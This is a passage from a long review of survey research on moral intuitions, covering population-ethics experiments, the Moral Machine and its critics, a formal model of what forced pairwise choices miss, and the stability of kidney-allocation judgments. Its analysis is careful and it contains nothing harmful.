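The bottom row is hard to read as a principle, because it would mean that more than one person in the greatest bliss imaginable is needed to make up for one person who feels slightly worse than neutral. The answers in that row varied a lot, so some participants probably gave low figures. But many seem to have assumed that a good world needs a comfortable majority of happy people and then adjusted a little for intensity.

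The word "positive" in the question may have encouraged this. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, suggests also asking what percentages would make the world "overall negative". If people required 62% to be unhappy before calling a world negative, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike, and calling worlds with a more even split neither positive nor negative. Caviola and colleagues asked only the positive version, so their results do not show whether people treat happiness and suffering alike.

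### Two questions, two ratios

A pilot study by the same team shows how much the ratio depends on the question. According to a comment on *The psychology of population ethics*, a summary of the research for effective altruists, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and X people who are generally happy. The median answer for X was 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1.

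At the first experiment's ratio of 3 to 1, 30 happy people would have been enough. Someone who applied a ratio of 100 to 1 to the percentage question would have answered 99%. The pilot's description of suffering also sounds milder than torture, which should have lowered the ratio.

One difference is that pushing a button makes the respondent responsible for the suffering. In an older pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and others intense pleasure. When some of them were asked how many people would have to receive a minute of pleasure, all but one said that no number was large enough. That looks more like a rule against inflicting pain than an exchange rate. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey in which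 about 45% of 99 people said that no number of extra happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering, so their answers, like those in the pilot, can't be reported as a finite ratio.

The response format also affects the average. Suppose one person thinks 51% of people must be happy and another thinks 99%. Their average is 75%, or 3 to 1. If they instead state how many happy people are needed for 10 unhappy ones, they say about 10 and 990, which average 500, or 50 to 1. The ratio changes even though neither person has changed their mind. Neither average describes either person's view, and *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), an anonymous review, objects to statements about what "people believe" for this reason.

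Averaging doesn't explain the button result, though, because the pilot's figure is a median. A median is always within one standard deviation of the mean, and the standard deviation in the first experiment was 17 points. The median there was therefore at most 93%, or about 13 to 1. The two questions did produce different answers, although different people answered them.

The choice of ratio can determine whether happiness or suffering is judged to predominate. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) applies the experimental ratios to a world poll in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average is about 5.3, so if 5 is neutral, happiness slightly predominates. When Contestabile multiplies the low scores by between 1.5 and 3, suffering makes up 59% of the total. With a constant weight, the same poll figures imply that suffering starts to predominate at about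 1.5, almost exactly the ratio people gave for mild experiences of equal intensity. A small change in the wording of the survey could therefore reverse the conclusion.

### Adding one person

In two further experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked whether adding one person would make a world better or worse, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. In the first, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives. They gave an average rating of 5.1 for adding someone at +100 and 3.1 for adding someone at −100. In the second, 369 participants each judged one addition, to either an empty world or a world of ten billion neutral people. On average, they rated adding a happy person 5.6 in the empty world and 4.7 in the populated one, and adding an unhappy person 2.4 in the empty world and 3.1 in the populated one.

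So participants did not regard creating happy people as neutral. They rated adding happy people about as good as adding unhappy people was bad. *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears, 2019) had reported a similar result, using the case of a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that both a happy life and a life of suffering would be relevant to the decision, while 15% thought that only suffering would be.

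Another comment on *The psychology of population ethics* objects that people might have been thinking of the effects on parents or society. The reply there is that the pattern also appeared in the empty world, where there is nobody else to affect.

It is harder to explain why people weighed suffering more heavily in the percentage questions but not here. Caviola and colleagues suggest that judging a change differs from judging a whole population. Bruers's reversed question might remove the conflict by showing that the result from the percentage questions came from their wording. The rating scale could also have hidden an asymmetry, since equal distances from its midpoint need not represent equal amounts of value. Someone who thinks a life of agony is three times as bad as a life of bliss is good can still answer 2 and 6.

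### Larger populations or happier ones

To find out whether people care about totals, the team asked 789 participants to choose between two civilisations, one ten times larger than the other. In each pair, the members of both civilisations were equally happy, equally unhappy or exactly neutral. A strict averagist would be indifferent. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the smaller civilisation and 7 a strong preference for the larger.

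| Members' lives | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

People preferred larger happy populations up to a point, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their aversion to unhappy populations kept growing with size. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, infers that the public would rather prevent enormous miserable populations than create enormous happy ones, and expects this asymmetry to grow if humanity settles space.

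The middle row weakens that extrapolation. People also gave lower ratings to neutral populations as they grew, and some said they worried about crowding, although the instructions had ruled out overpopulation. As the populations grow, the gap between the neutral and unhappy ratings shrinks from 1.61 to 1.16, and the gap between happy and neutral from 0.47 to 0.23. People still appear to care more about avoiding unhappy lives than adding happy ones, but this difference does not grow with population size once we subtract their general dislike of crowds.

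Participants cared about averages too. Another 825 people compared populations with equal total happiness, such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40. They clearly preferred the smaller, happier group. Only 47% recognised afterwards that the totals were equal, but people who answered all the follow-up questions correctly showed the same preference.

### What changed when people reflected

In the last two experiments, one population had the better average and the other had the better total. The researchers told half the participants to answer quickly and follow their gut reaction, and the other half to think hard and not follow it blindly. In one experiment, 461 people compared 1,000 people at +100 or −100 with a larger population whose lives were less extreme. In the other, 482 people compared a population of 1,000 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 whose lives were less extreme. The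 table shows some of the results on a scale from 1 (favouring the better average) to 7 (favouring the better total).

| Choice | Gut reaction | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 at +100, or 100,000 at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 1,000 at +100, or 100,000 at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 1,000 at +100, or a billion at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 at +100, with or without 1,000 more at +10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 at −100, with or without 1,000 more at −90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

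In the bottom row, the extra thousand people raise the average from −100 to −95 but nearly double the total suffering. Participants leaned towards the world with the extra people, even after reflection.

Reflection moved answers towards the total, but the instructions explained only about 2% of the variation between people. Reflection also did not make people totalists. Across all the choices in the first of these experiments, the reflective groups averaged 3.9 for happy populations and 4.0 for unhappy ones, where 4 means indifference.

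It is also unclear why the reflective group was less averagist. Most of the questions gave the average, but people had to multiply to find the total, so the reflective group may simply have had time for the arithmetic. No group answered without instructions, so hurrying may have made one group more averagist rather than reflection making the other less so. Telling people not to follow their gut reaction blindly also suggests to them that it might be wrong. Each person received only one instruction, so the results can't show whether anyone revised a view.

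### The general question and the cases

After the comparisons with and without an extra thousand people, the researchers asked the same participants in general terms how good or bad it is for new people to come into existence if their lives are less intensely happy, or less intensely unhappy, than the current average. Participants rated adding the happy people as good (4.85 out of 7) and adding the unhappy people as bad (3.31), as a totalist would. But 27% of those asked about happy people and 35% of those asked about unhappy people gave a totalist answer to the general question after leaning the other way in the comparisons. The correlations between the two kinds of answer were only 0.31 and 0.18.

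People's answer to the general question may not be their real principle. The general question directs attention to the new lives, while a side-by-side comparison presents two whole populations, and Caviola and colleagues think people may judge each population as a unit. Someone could believe that no miserable person should be created and still think a world where everyone is in agony is worse than a larger one where half the people suffer slightly less. But they could not follow both judgments when deciding whether to create the extra thousand people.

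Some of the excluded answers may also have expressed principles. In this experiment, 67 of the 613 people recruited rejected the premise that lives below zero are not worth living, which is itself an ethical position. The results were similar with everyone included, but the anonymous reviewer objects that asking people to accept such premises selects those willing to reason in utilitarian terms. In the experiment with the larger populations, 159 of 622 recruits misunderstood level 0, including 96 who thought it meant extreme unhappiness.

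Repeating the questions with new wording and in other countries would help to separate people's principles from their reactions to the format. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, describes a search that found no follow-up studies. The nine experiments also questioned each participant on only one occasion, so they don't show whether someone who answers 75% today would give the same answer next week.

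## The Moral Machine and the principles that forced choices miss

Caviola's team asked people to judge whole populations, but researchers who want machines to follow public values usually ask about single cases and infer general principles from the answers. The largest project of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill after its brakes fail.

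### Forty million choices about whom to spare

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma shows two pictures of what happens if a car stays on course or swerves. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer and cannot answer that the two are equally bad, so every dilemma is a forced choice.

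Visitors answer in sessions of 13 dilemmas, one of which is entirely random. The software draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two for each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. In every dilemma it also varies whether the characters are pedestrians or passengers, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car does nothing. Hardly anyone sees the same dilemma twice, so the data can't show how consistently one person judges the same case.

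To separate the nine attributes, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much each feature of an option contributes to people's choices. For each attribute they calculated the difference between two probabilities, averaged over all the other attributes. For age, the result was

P(sparing the young) − P(sparing the old) = 0.49

When visitors to the Moral Machine had to spare either the young or the old, they spared the young about 75% of the time. Because this figure pools everyone's answers, it doesn't show how much individuals differ.

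The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were weak. In an optional survey, 492,921 visitors gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly East Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster of Latin American countries and places with French influence. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

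Participants chose to visit the site, so they may not represent their countries. The dilemmas also specify exactly who everyone is and who will die, which no real car could know.

It is also unclear what the choices imply for policy. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues thought this rule clashed with public opinion, and warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. But the dilemmas did not let visitors say whether they agreed with the rule.

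### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave people the option to treat lives equally. In their main study, 2,352 people from samples roughly representative of the United States and Britain answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single attribute. For 1,129 of them, each question had two answers, for example to kill elderly people and save children or to do the reverse. The other 1,223 had a third option, which in this example was to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

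Participants with two options answered much as visitors to the Moral Machine had. When equal treatment was offered as a third option, it was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives. In the two-option group, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but 97.9% of those with three options wanted cars to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, and both groups answered questions about policy, so the difference in their answers comes from the options offered and not from asking about policies instead of individual cases.

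These answers are less contradictory than they look. Someone who thinks gender should not matter may still lean slightly towards saving the woman if the two options differ in no other way, and with only two options, that slight leaning produces the same answer as a firm conviction.

In a further study with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). For lawfulness, however, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended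 on age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants.

Bigman and Gray also ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine with Black and white characters. The combined responses might well show a racial bias, but that would not mean people want self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

### The reply and the sliders

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the way researchers measure preferences affects the results, but they object mainly to Bigman and Gray's wording. The word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that the more neutral wording in Bigman and Gray's second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.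 The wording can't explain the whole result, though, because large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

They also argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, since the groups always differed in at least one other respect. They could, for instance, have always let the car stay on course. If millions had done this, age would have had no effect. This is a fair defence of the finding on age, where the effect was large. It works less well for attributes with little effect, such as gender, because visitors who don't care whether cars consider gender would produce the same data as visitors who firmly believe that cars must not.

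The reply also presents unpublished evidence. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Each slider started at roughly the position implied by the visitor's choices. More than 99% of the people who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave 585,531 sets of answers. The table compares these answers with the choices in the dilemmas and with the results of the main study by Bigman and Gray.

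| Attribute | Preference in the dilemmas | Most common slider answers | Most common answer with an equal-treatment option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans or pets | Strong, for humans | Favour humans | Not asked |
| More or fewer lives | Strong, for more | Favour more | Save more |
| Young or old | Strong, for the young | Favour the young | Equal treatment |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Strong, for legally | Favour legally | Equal treatment |
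| High or low status | For high status | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Fit or less fit | Weak, for the fit | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Women or men | Weak, for women | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Weak, for pedestrians | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Staying on course or swerving | Weak, for staying | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |

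The two teams agree on more than their dispute suggests. People who could express a preference for equality on gender and fitness usually did. On social status, Awad and colleagues concede that the dilemmas may have picked up an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. A policymaker who saw only the forced choices would have thought the public held a principle that most people reject when asked.

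The results on age are harder to interpret. Slider users may have stayed close to a starting point that already favoured the young, although the pattern was the same among people who moved that slider. They had also just spent a session choosing who would die. Bigman and Gray's participants considered a policy that involved no particular child, and the option most of them chose did not mention killing. An experiment would have to vary the starting point and the wording separately to show how much each contributed. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences in different ways or bring out inconsistent preferences that people have not yet worked out.

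### Animations and additional options

Researchers have since tested other features of the format, though on a much smaller scale. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed line drawings of traffic situations to 103 people and 3D animations of the same situations to another 101. Both groups also read a description, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various considerations were to what the car should do. In situations with little danger, people who saw animations rated damage to the car as less relevant than people who saw drawings did (an average of about 3.1 versus 3.8), and physical harm to people as more relevant (3.77 versus 3.58). In dangerous situations, they rated the pedestrian's moral responsibility for the risk as more relevant (3.55 versus 3.12).

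Gros and colleagues' view that the animations made people more utilitarian is doubtful, since blaming a pedestrian for the danger has little to do with minimising total harm, and ratings for social status also rose. The animations may simply have looked more dangerous. Participants who saw them recognised low-danger situations as such in only 50% of answers, compared with 60% for the drawings. The participants were mostly students, and the researchers tested the two groups about a year apart. The animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth and detail as well as movement, so the study can't show which feature changed the ratings.

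In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on 307 dilemmas they had written, based on film plots or on situations AI systems might face. They added two options to each original pair. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by including someone left out of the original dilemma. Five people judged each dilemma, and the majority vote counted as the human answer.

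One of the two added options won in about 61% of the dilemmas, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen at random among the four. The compromise accounts for the difference. It won 36% of the dilemmas, while the option that changed the terms won 25% and the original two won an average of 19% each. With five voters per dilemma, a single vote could often have changed the winner. The instructions may also have favoured the added options by emphasising feasibility and conflict resolution.

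The extra options also changed the values researchers would infer from the answers. Choi and colleagues had a language model label the values behind each chosen option. In the film dilemmas, wisdom's share of the values behind people's choices was 5.8 percentage points higher with four options than with two, while the share for justice was 3.7 points lower and the share for truthfulness 3.5 points lower. A person who picks the honest option over the kind one may do so only because no option let them be both, rather than because they rank honesty above kindness in general.

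### Priorities about a whole rule

Equal treatment makes more sense as a requirement on the car's general rule than on its choice in a single accident, where the car has to kill somebody whatever it does. For example, if a man and a woman changed places, the car should still steer the same way. A single accident can't show whether the car meets this requirement.

Flanigan and Si (2026) give a mathematical account of this problem in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a decision rule specifies what to do in every possible case. A person has several priorities, for example that a car should save as many people as possible, protect their family and not harm one group far more often than another. Each priority gives every rule a score, and each has a weight for how much it matters to that person. Flanigan and Si do not assume that the person can always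 combine the priorities into a single ranking.

A pairwise comparison concerns only one case, so the model needs a link between rules and cases. Flanigan and Si call it the projection gap, which is the gain from making one decision instead of another in a single case while the rest of the rule stays fixed. If u is the score that a priority gives to a rule, the gap between decisions y and y′ is

gap = u(rule with y in this case) − u(same rule with y′ in this case)

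Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases, and a person scores a rule by the share of cases in which the car saves the larger group. Saving the larger group in one case adds 0.01 to the score, whatever the car does in the other 99. A priority is perfectly separable if, as here, the difference in score between two decisions in a case doesn't depend on the rest of the rule. It is inseparable if the rest of the rule can change which decision is better.

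### Two cases and four rules

A rule covering just two cases is enough to show what can go wrong. In each case, the car must harm a member of group A or a member of group B. The person wants the harm split equally between the groups, so they score a rule as minus the squared difference between group A's share of the harm and one half.

| Harmed in case 1 | Harmed in case 2 | A's share of the harm | Score |
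| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 1 | −1/4 |
| A | B | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | B | 0 | −1/4 |

This person clearly prefers both mixed rules to both one-sided ones. Now suppose a researcher asks only about case 1, without specifying what happens in case 2. If the car harms A in case 2, harming B instead of A in case 1 raises the score from −1/4 to 0. If the car harms B in case 2, harming A in case 1 is better by the same amount. If the person averages over the two possibilities, the difference between harming A and harming B in case 1 is zero.

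Someone who doesn't care which group suffers also has a gap of zero. Both people might answer at random, and then no number of questions about single cases would distinguish them. One question about rules, such as whether the car should harm A both times or each group once, would be enough.

### Which principles disappear

Flanigan and Si prove that this holds generally for what they call perfectly inseparable priorities, where exactly half of the possible backgrounds favour each decision by the same amount. Removing such a priority from a person's values leaves the pattern of their answers to single comparisons unchanged, apart from how noisy those answers seem. Even with unlimited data of this kind, and knowing in advance that the person might hold the priority, a researcher could not tell whether its weight was zero, almost the whole total, or anything in between.

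They show that three familiar principles can disappear in this way. Egalitarianism, in their sense, requires that nobody receive too little in the long run. Proportionality requires that each group receive its proper share of benefits or harms. Equal treatment requires the same decision in two cases that differ only in something like race or gender. Whether a principle disappears completely depends on the set of cases. They also prove a weaker but more general result for egalitarianism. When at least three people compete for goods, two at a time, no comparison by itself determines which decision an egalitarian should prefer.

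A minor priority can then seem to be the only one. In one of their examples, a rule decides which of two people gets each of two goods, and one of the people is the respondent's relative. Suppose the respondent gives egalitarianism a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. Giving one good to each person scores 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, because it fully satisfies egalitarianism and half satisfies the family preference. Giving both goods to the relative scores only 0.1. But egalitarianism does not affect answers about one good at a time, so the respondent leans towards the relative in both comparisons. A standard learning method would learn from these answers to give the relative everything, and it would still pass a test of held-out prediction.

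When the gaps don't cancel exactly, the answers contain some evidence of the principle, but a researcher can easily misread it. Suppose the person in the two-case example thinks A should bear 40% of the harm instead of half. The scores are now −0.36 for harming A twice, −0.01 for harming each group once and −0.16 for harming B twice. In a single case, harming B is better by 0.35 if the other case harms A, and worse by 0.15 if the other case harms B. On average, harming B is better by 0.10, so the person tends to choose it in both cases. The researcher then infers a rule that always harms B, although the person would much prefer either rule that harms each group once.

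Common statistical models cannot represent any of this. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley-Terry model and its relatives, which explain choices by differences between the options' scores, are the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is undecided.

Stating the learned principles in words doesn't remove the difficulty. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) proposes collecting the public's answers to short cases and having software extract a readable policy from them. In its example, a care robot should tell the doctor that a patient has refused medicine if the refusal would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a substantial benefit. Because these conditions compare two actions in one case, a policy of this form cannot express a principle such as "the same patients should not always lose".

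### How people fill in the rest of the rule

People could deal with what the question leaves out in ways other than averaging. Flanigan and Si allow any method that satisfies two conditions. First, the result can't depend on which background produces which gap, so no background counts as more likely or more important than another. Second, if every background gives the same gap, the combined gap must equal it. For example, people could respond only to the largest gap on each side. In the first example that would be 1/4 for harming A and 1/4 for harming B, so a comparison would still show no preference. Flanigan and Si also assume that people combine the backgrounds within each priority before weighing the priorities against each other, and they leave the reverse order to future work.

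The first condition is the most questionable, because people often have a particular background in mind. Someone who believes that cars already harm group A more often may choose to harm B to restore the balance. Their answer would be evidence about proportionality, but a researcher could mistake it for hostility towards B. Someone who remembers their earlier answers might alternate between the groups to keep the totals even, which would look like random error in a standard analysis. Flanigan and Si suggest that some of the apparent inconsistency in people's choices may come from principles that single comparisons can't express.

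### Indifference and conflict

A forced choice can also hide why someone finds a question hard to answer. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, where no priority gives much reason to choose either option, from conflict, where strong priorities pull in opposite directions. Most people would be indifferent about whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but they might be conflicted over whether it should hit their mother or 1,000 strangers.

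The model distinguishes indifference from conflict by adding up the support for each option separately. A person is indifferent if the total support is below a threshold. They are in conflict if the total is above that threshold but the difference between the two sides, as a fraction of the total, is below a second threshold. The table uses 0.25 for both thresholds, as Flanigan and Si do in some of their simulations.

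| Support for the first option | Support for the second option | Total | Difference | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | Indifference |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | Conflict |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Preference for the first |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts an even split in both of the first two rows. The distinction matters for policy, though. If people are indifferent, a policymaker can choose freely or defer to somebody who cares more, but if they are conflicted, either choice will violate something important to them.

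The definitions also affect the two-case example in a way that Flanigan and Si do not explore, because their proofs about lost principles assume that nobody is ever undecided. A person who averages over the backgrounds finds no support for either side and would report indifference, even though they care deeply about sharing the harm. A person who responds to the largest gap on each side finds support of 1/4 for both and would report conflict. With a "can't decide" button, only the second person's response would give a researcher any hint that an important principle was involved.

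### Simulated people who can say they are undecided

To find out how indecision affects learning, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing between candidates for some benefit. Each candidate had five features, and each of the 40 simulated people had a different set of weights for them. After every answer, the software picked a new question predicted to be especially informative about the weights.

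In one set of simulations, everyone had to choose even when undecided, and the software wrongly assumed that their choices followed the standard model. The table shows the loss from selecting candidates with the learned rule. It gives the average loss as a percentage of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a percentage of the largest possible gap.

| How undecided people made the forced choice | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
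| --- | --- | --- |
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature that clearly favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing an answer therefore did little harm in most decisions. But the average loss is a poor guide when a rare mistake could mean that someone doesn't get a kidney. The learned weights were also less accurate than the small average losses suggest, with errors between 14% and 24% of the maximum possible. A rule can usually select the right candidate and still misrepresent what the person considers important.

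In the other simulations, people could report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 for people who always chose, even though their choices followed the standard model perfectly. When the software discarded the questions that people could not decide, the error was 0.34. With reports of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask one person.

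Indecision is informative because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced. Suppose a researcher knows only that someone values a dependant at between 0 and 10 years of a patient's life, and asks whether one dependant outweighs five years. A choice shows which half of the range is more likely. "I can't decide" suggests a value close to five, which may narrow the range much further. Discarding such answers loses this information and biases the sample towards easy questions.

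Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict barely affected the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" option would be enough if speed were the only concern. At the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything, forced choices did better. However, that result depends on the standard model's assumption that people resolve even severe indecision in an orderly way.

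### What remains untested on people

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "can't decide" to save effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when software does not choose the questions. Their evidence from people is limited. They re-examined the transcripts of 20 interviews about kidney allocation and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or arguing back and forth, in 18 of them.

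Every priority in the simulations was also perfectly separable, so the results don't show that a "can't decide" option would recover a lost concern for proportionality or equal treatment. To capture such concerns, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in their own words and using these descriptions to interpret their choices. Translating the descriptions into scores requires judgment. "Save as many people as possible" could mean saving the most people in most cases, or that a single exception makes a rule unacceptable. Even with a perfect translation, researchers cannot learn the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority from comparisons of single cases, so they would also need to ask about rules.

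Bigman and Gray's third study, in which people chose between two cars, is a simple example of such a question. However, the participants did not also decide a series of single accidents. An experiment in which the same people did both would show how often they would reject the rule inferred from their choices.

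## Kidney allocation choices repeated over two weeks

The Moral Machine's data can't show whether people would have given the same answers again. A research group centred on Duke University has tested this with another forced choice, in which two patients need a kidney transplant but only one kidney is available. Participants read a short list of facts about each patient and choose who should get the kidney. The other patient stays on dialysis and may die waiting.

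### The same patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people online for Study One and 82 for Study Two. Each study had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so a participant in Study Two could see the same pair twenty times. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed only the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

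In Study Two, the facts about each patient were the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependants, their years on the waiting list, the hours per week they could work afterwards, and their obesity. Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain twice as many years as the second, had a dependant, could work and was less obese. Nearly everyone agreed on the easy pairs, but the other three divided people. Average response stability for the easy pairs was between 99.0% and 99.6%.

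| Patient A | Patient B | Choices of A | Average response stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 years gained, 2 dependants, 5 years waiting, 10 work hours, normal weight | 20 years gained, 1 dependant, 7 years waiting, 30 work hours, overweight | 63% | 85.8% |
| 10 years gained, 1 dependant, 5 years waiting, 20 work hours, underweight | 20 years gained, no dependants, 3 years waiting, 40 work hours, obese | 53% | 86.4% |
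| 5 years gained, no dependants, 7 years waiting, 20 work hours, normal weight | 10 years gained, 2 dependants, 3 years waiting, 30 work hours, obese | 72% | 87.9% |

Individual stability ranged from 50% to 100% on these pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs. Study One used simpler descriptions, and only one of its pairs was controversial. Its average stability was 89.7%.

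### What 86% means

A stability of 86% sounds higher than it is. It means that a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, which is not the chance that two of their answers match. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one. If the answers are independent, the chance of this is

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

So someone with 86% stability would contradict themselves about a quarter of the time if a researcher asked them the same question twice. Average agreement across all participants is slightly higher, at roughly 80%, because some never changed their answers and others answered almost at random.

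In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of ratings of sacrificial dilemmas reversed after a week. That figure is a share of pairs of answers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 14% instability here. The comparable figure for the controversial kidney choices is 20% or more. The kidney question has no midpoint, and the researchers chose the controversial cases because they expected disagreement, so the difference doesn't show that kidney choices are less stable in general. The results do show that replacing bizarre trolley stories with a realistic medical decision is not enough to produce steady answers.

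### Close calls

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over answers that matched it, averaging 13.7 and 9.1 seconds respectively for the middle pair in the table. Accidental selections can't account for much either, since people went back in fewer than 2% of cases when asked to confirm their choice. The number of differences between the patients wasn't decisive, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and still had a stability of 99%.

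Answers were less stable when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers and used it to score the patients in each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, the gap between the two scores correlated at 0.43 with stability. We would expect this pattern if people had fixed weights but answered with some random error, because a small error can reverse a close choice but not a lopsided one.

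Close calls, where a single answer is least reliable, are also the most useful questions. Someone who chooses a patient who is better in every way reveals nothing about how many years of life a dependant is worth to them. To learn that, a researcher needs to ask about pairs near the point where the person would switch.

### A larger study with eight features

The samples in these studies were small. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions without failing an attention check. The results describe only these 404, who may well be more conscientious than those who dropped out.

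Each patient now had eight features: child dependants, life-years gained, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons again appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal or nearly equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. For example, one patient had waited longer, could work more, had no convictions and was of normal weight, while the other had more dependants, would gain more years, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

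The researchers measured response stability for each person and each repeated pair as

response stability = (times the person chose their more frequent answer) / (times the pair appeared)

The lowest possible value is 0.5. On average, people departed from their more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and less often on the two pairs with a lopsided balance of features. At a rate of 20%, two independent answers to the same pair would agree only 68% of the time.

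Even this somewhat overstates how consistent people are, because the formula counts whichever answer is more common, and random answers usually don't split evenly. Over three sessions a pair appears six times, and a person answering at random would have an average stability of about 0.66. In Boerstler's Study Two, where a pair appears twenty times, the same person would score about 0.59.

Stability was again lower on closer calls and for people whose choices seemed to depend on many features, and slightly lower for people who took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise, since it is related to how people were thinking. The association with close calls does not support that conclusion, because random noise would produce it too.

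### Does the person's rule change?

Repeated pairs make up at most a fifth of the data. To use the rest, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then used each pair of models from the same person to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients, and counted how often the predictions matched. They call this agreement model stability. The table gives the results for Study Two.

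| Models compared | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| A simulated person who never deviates from a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.6% |

The 79.6% figure is better than it looks because, as the bottom row shows, two models can disagree on more than a tenth of cases even when the person is perfectly consistent. Sixty answers are too few to determine a person's rule. People's inconsistency accounts for the remaining nine points of disagreement.

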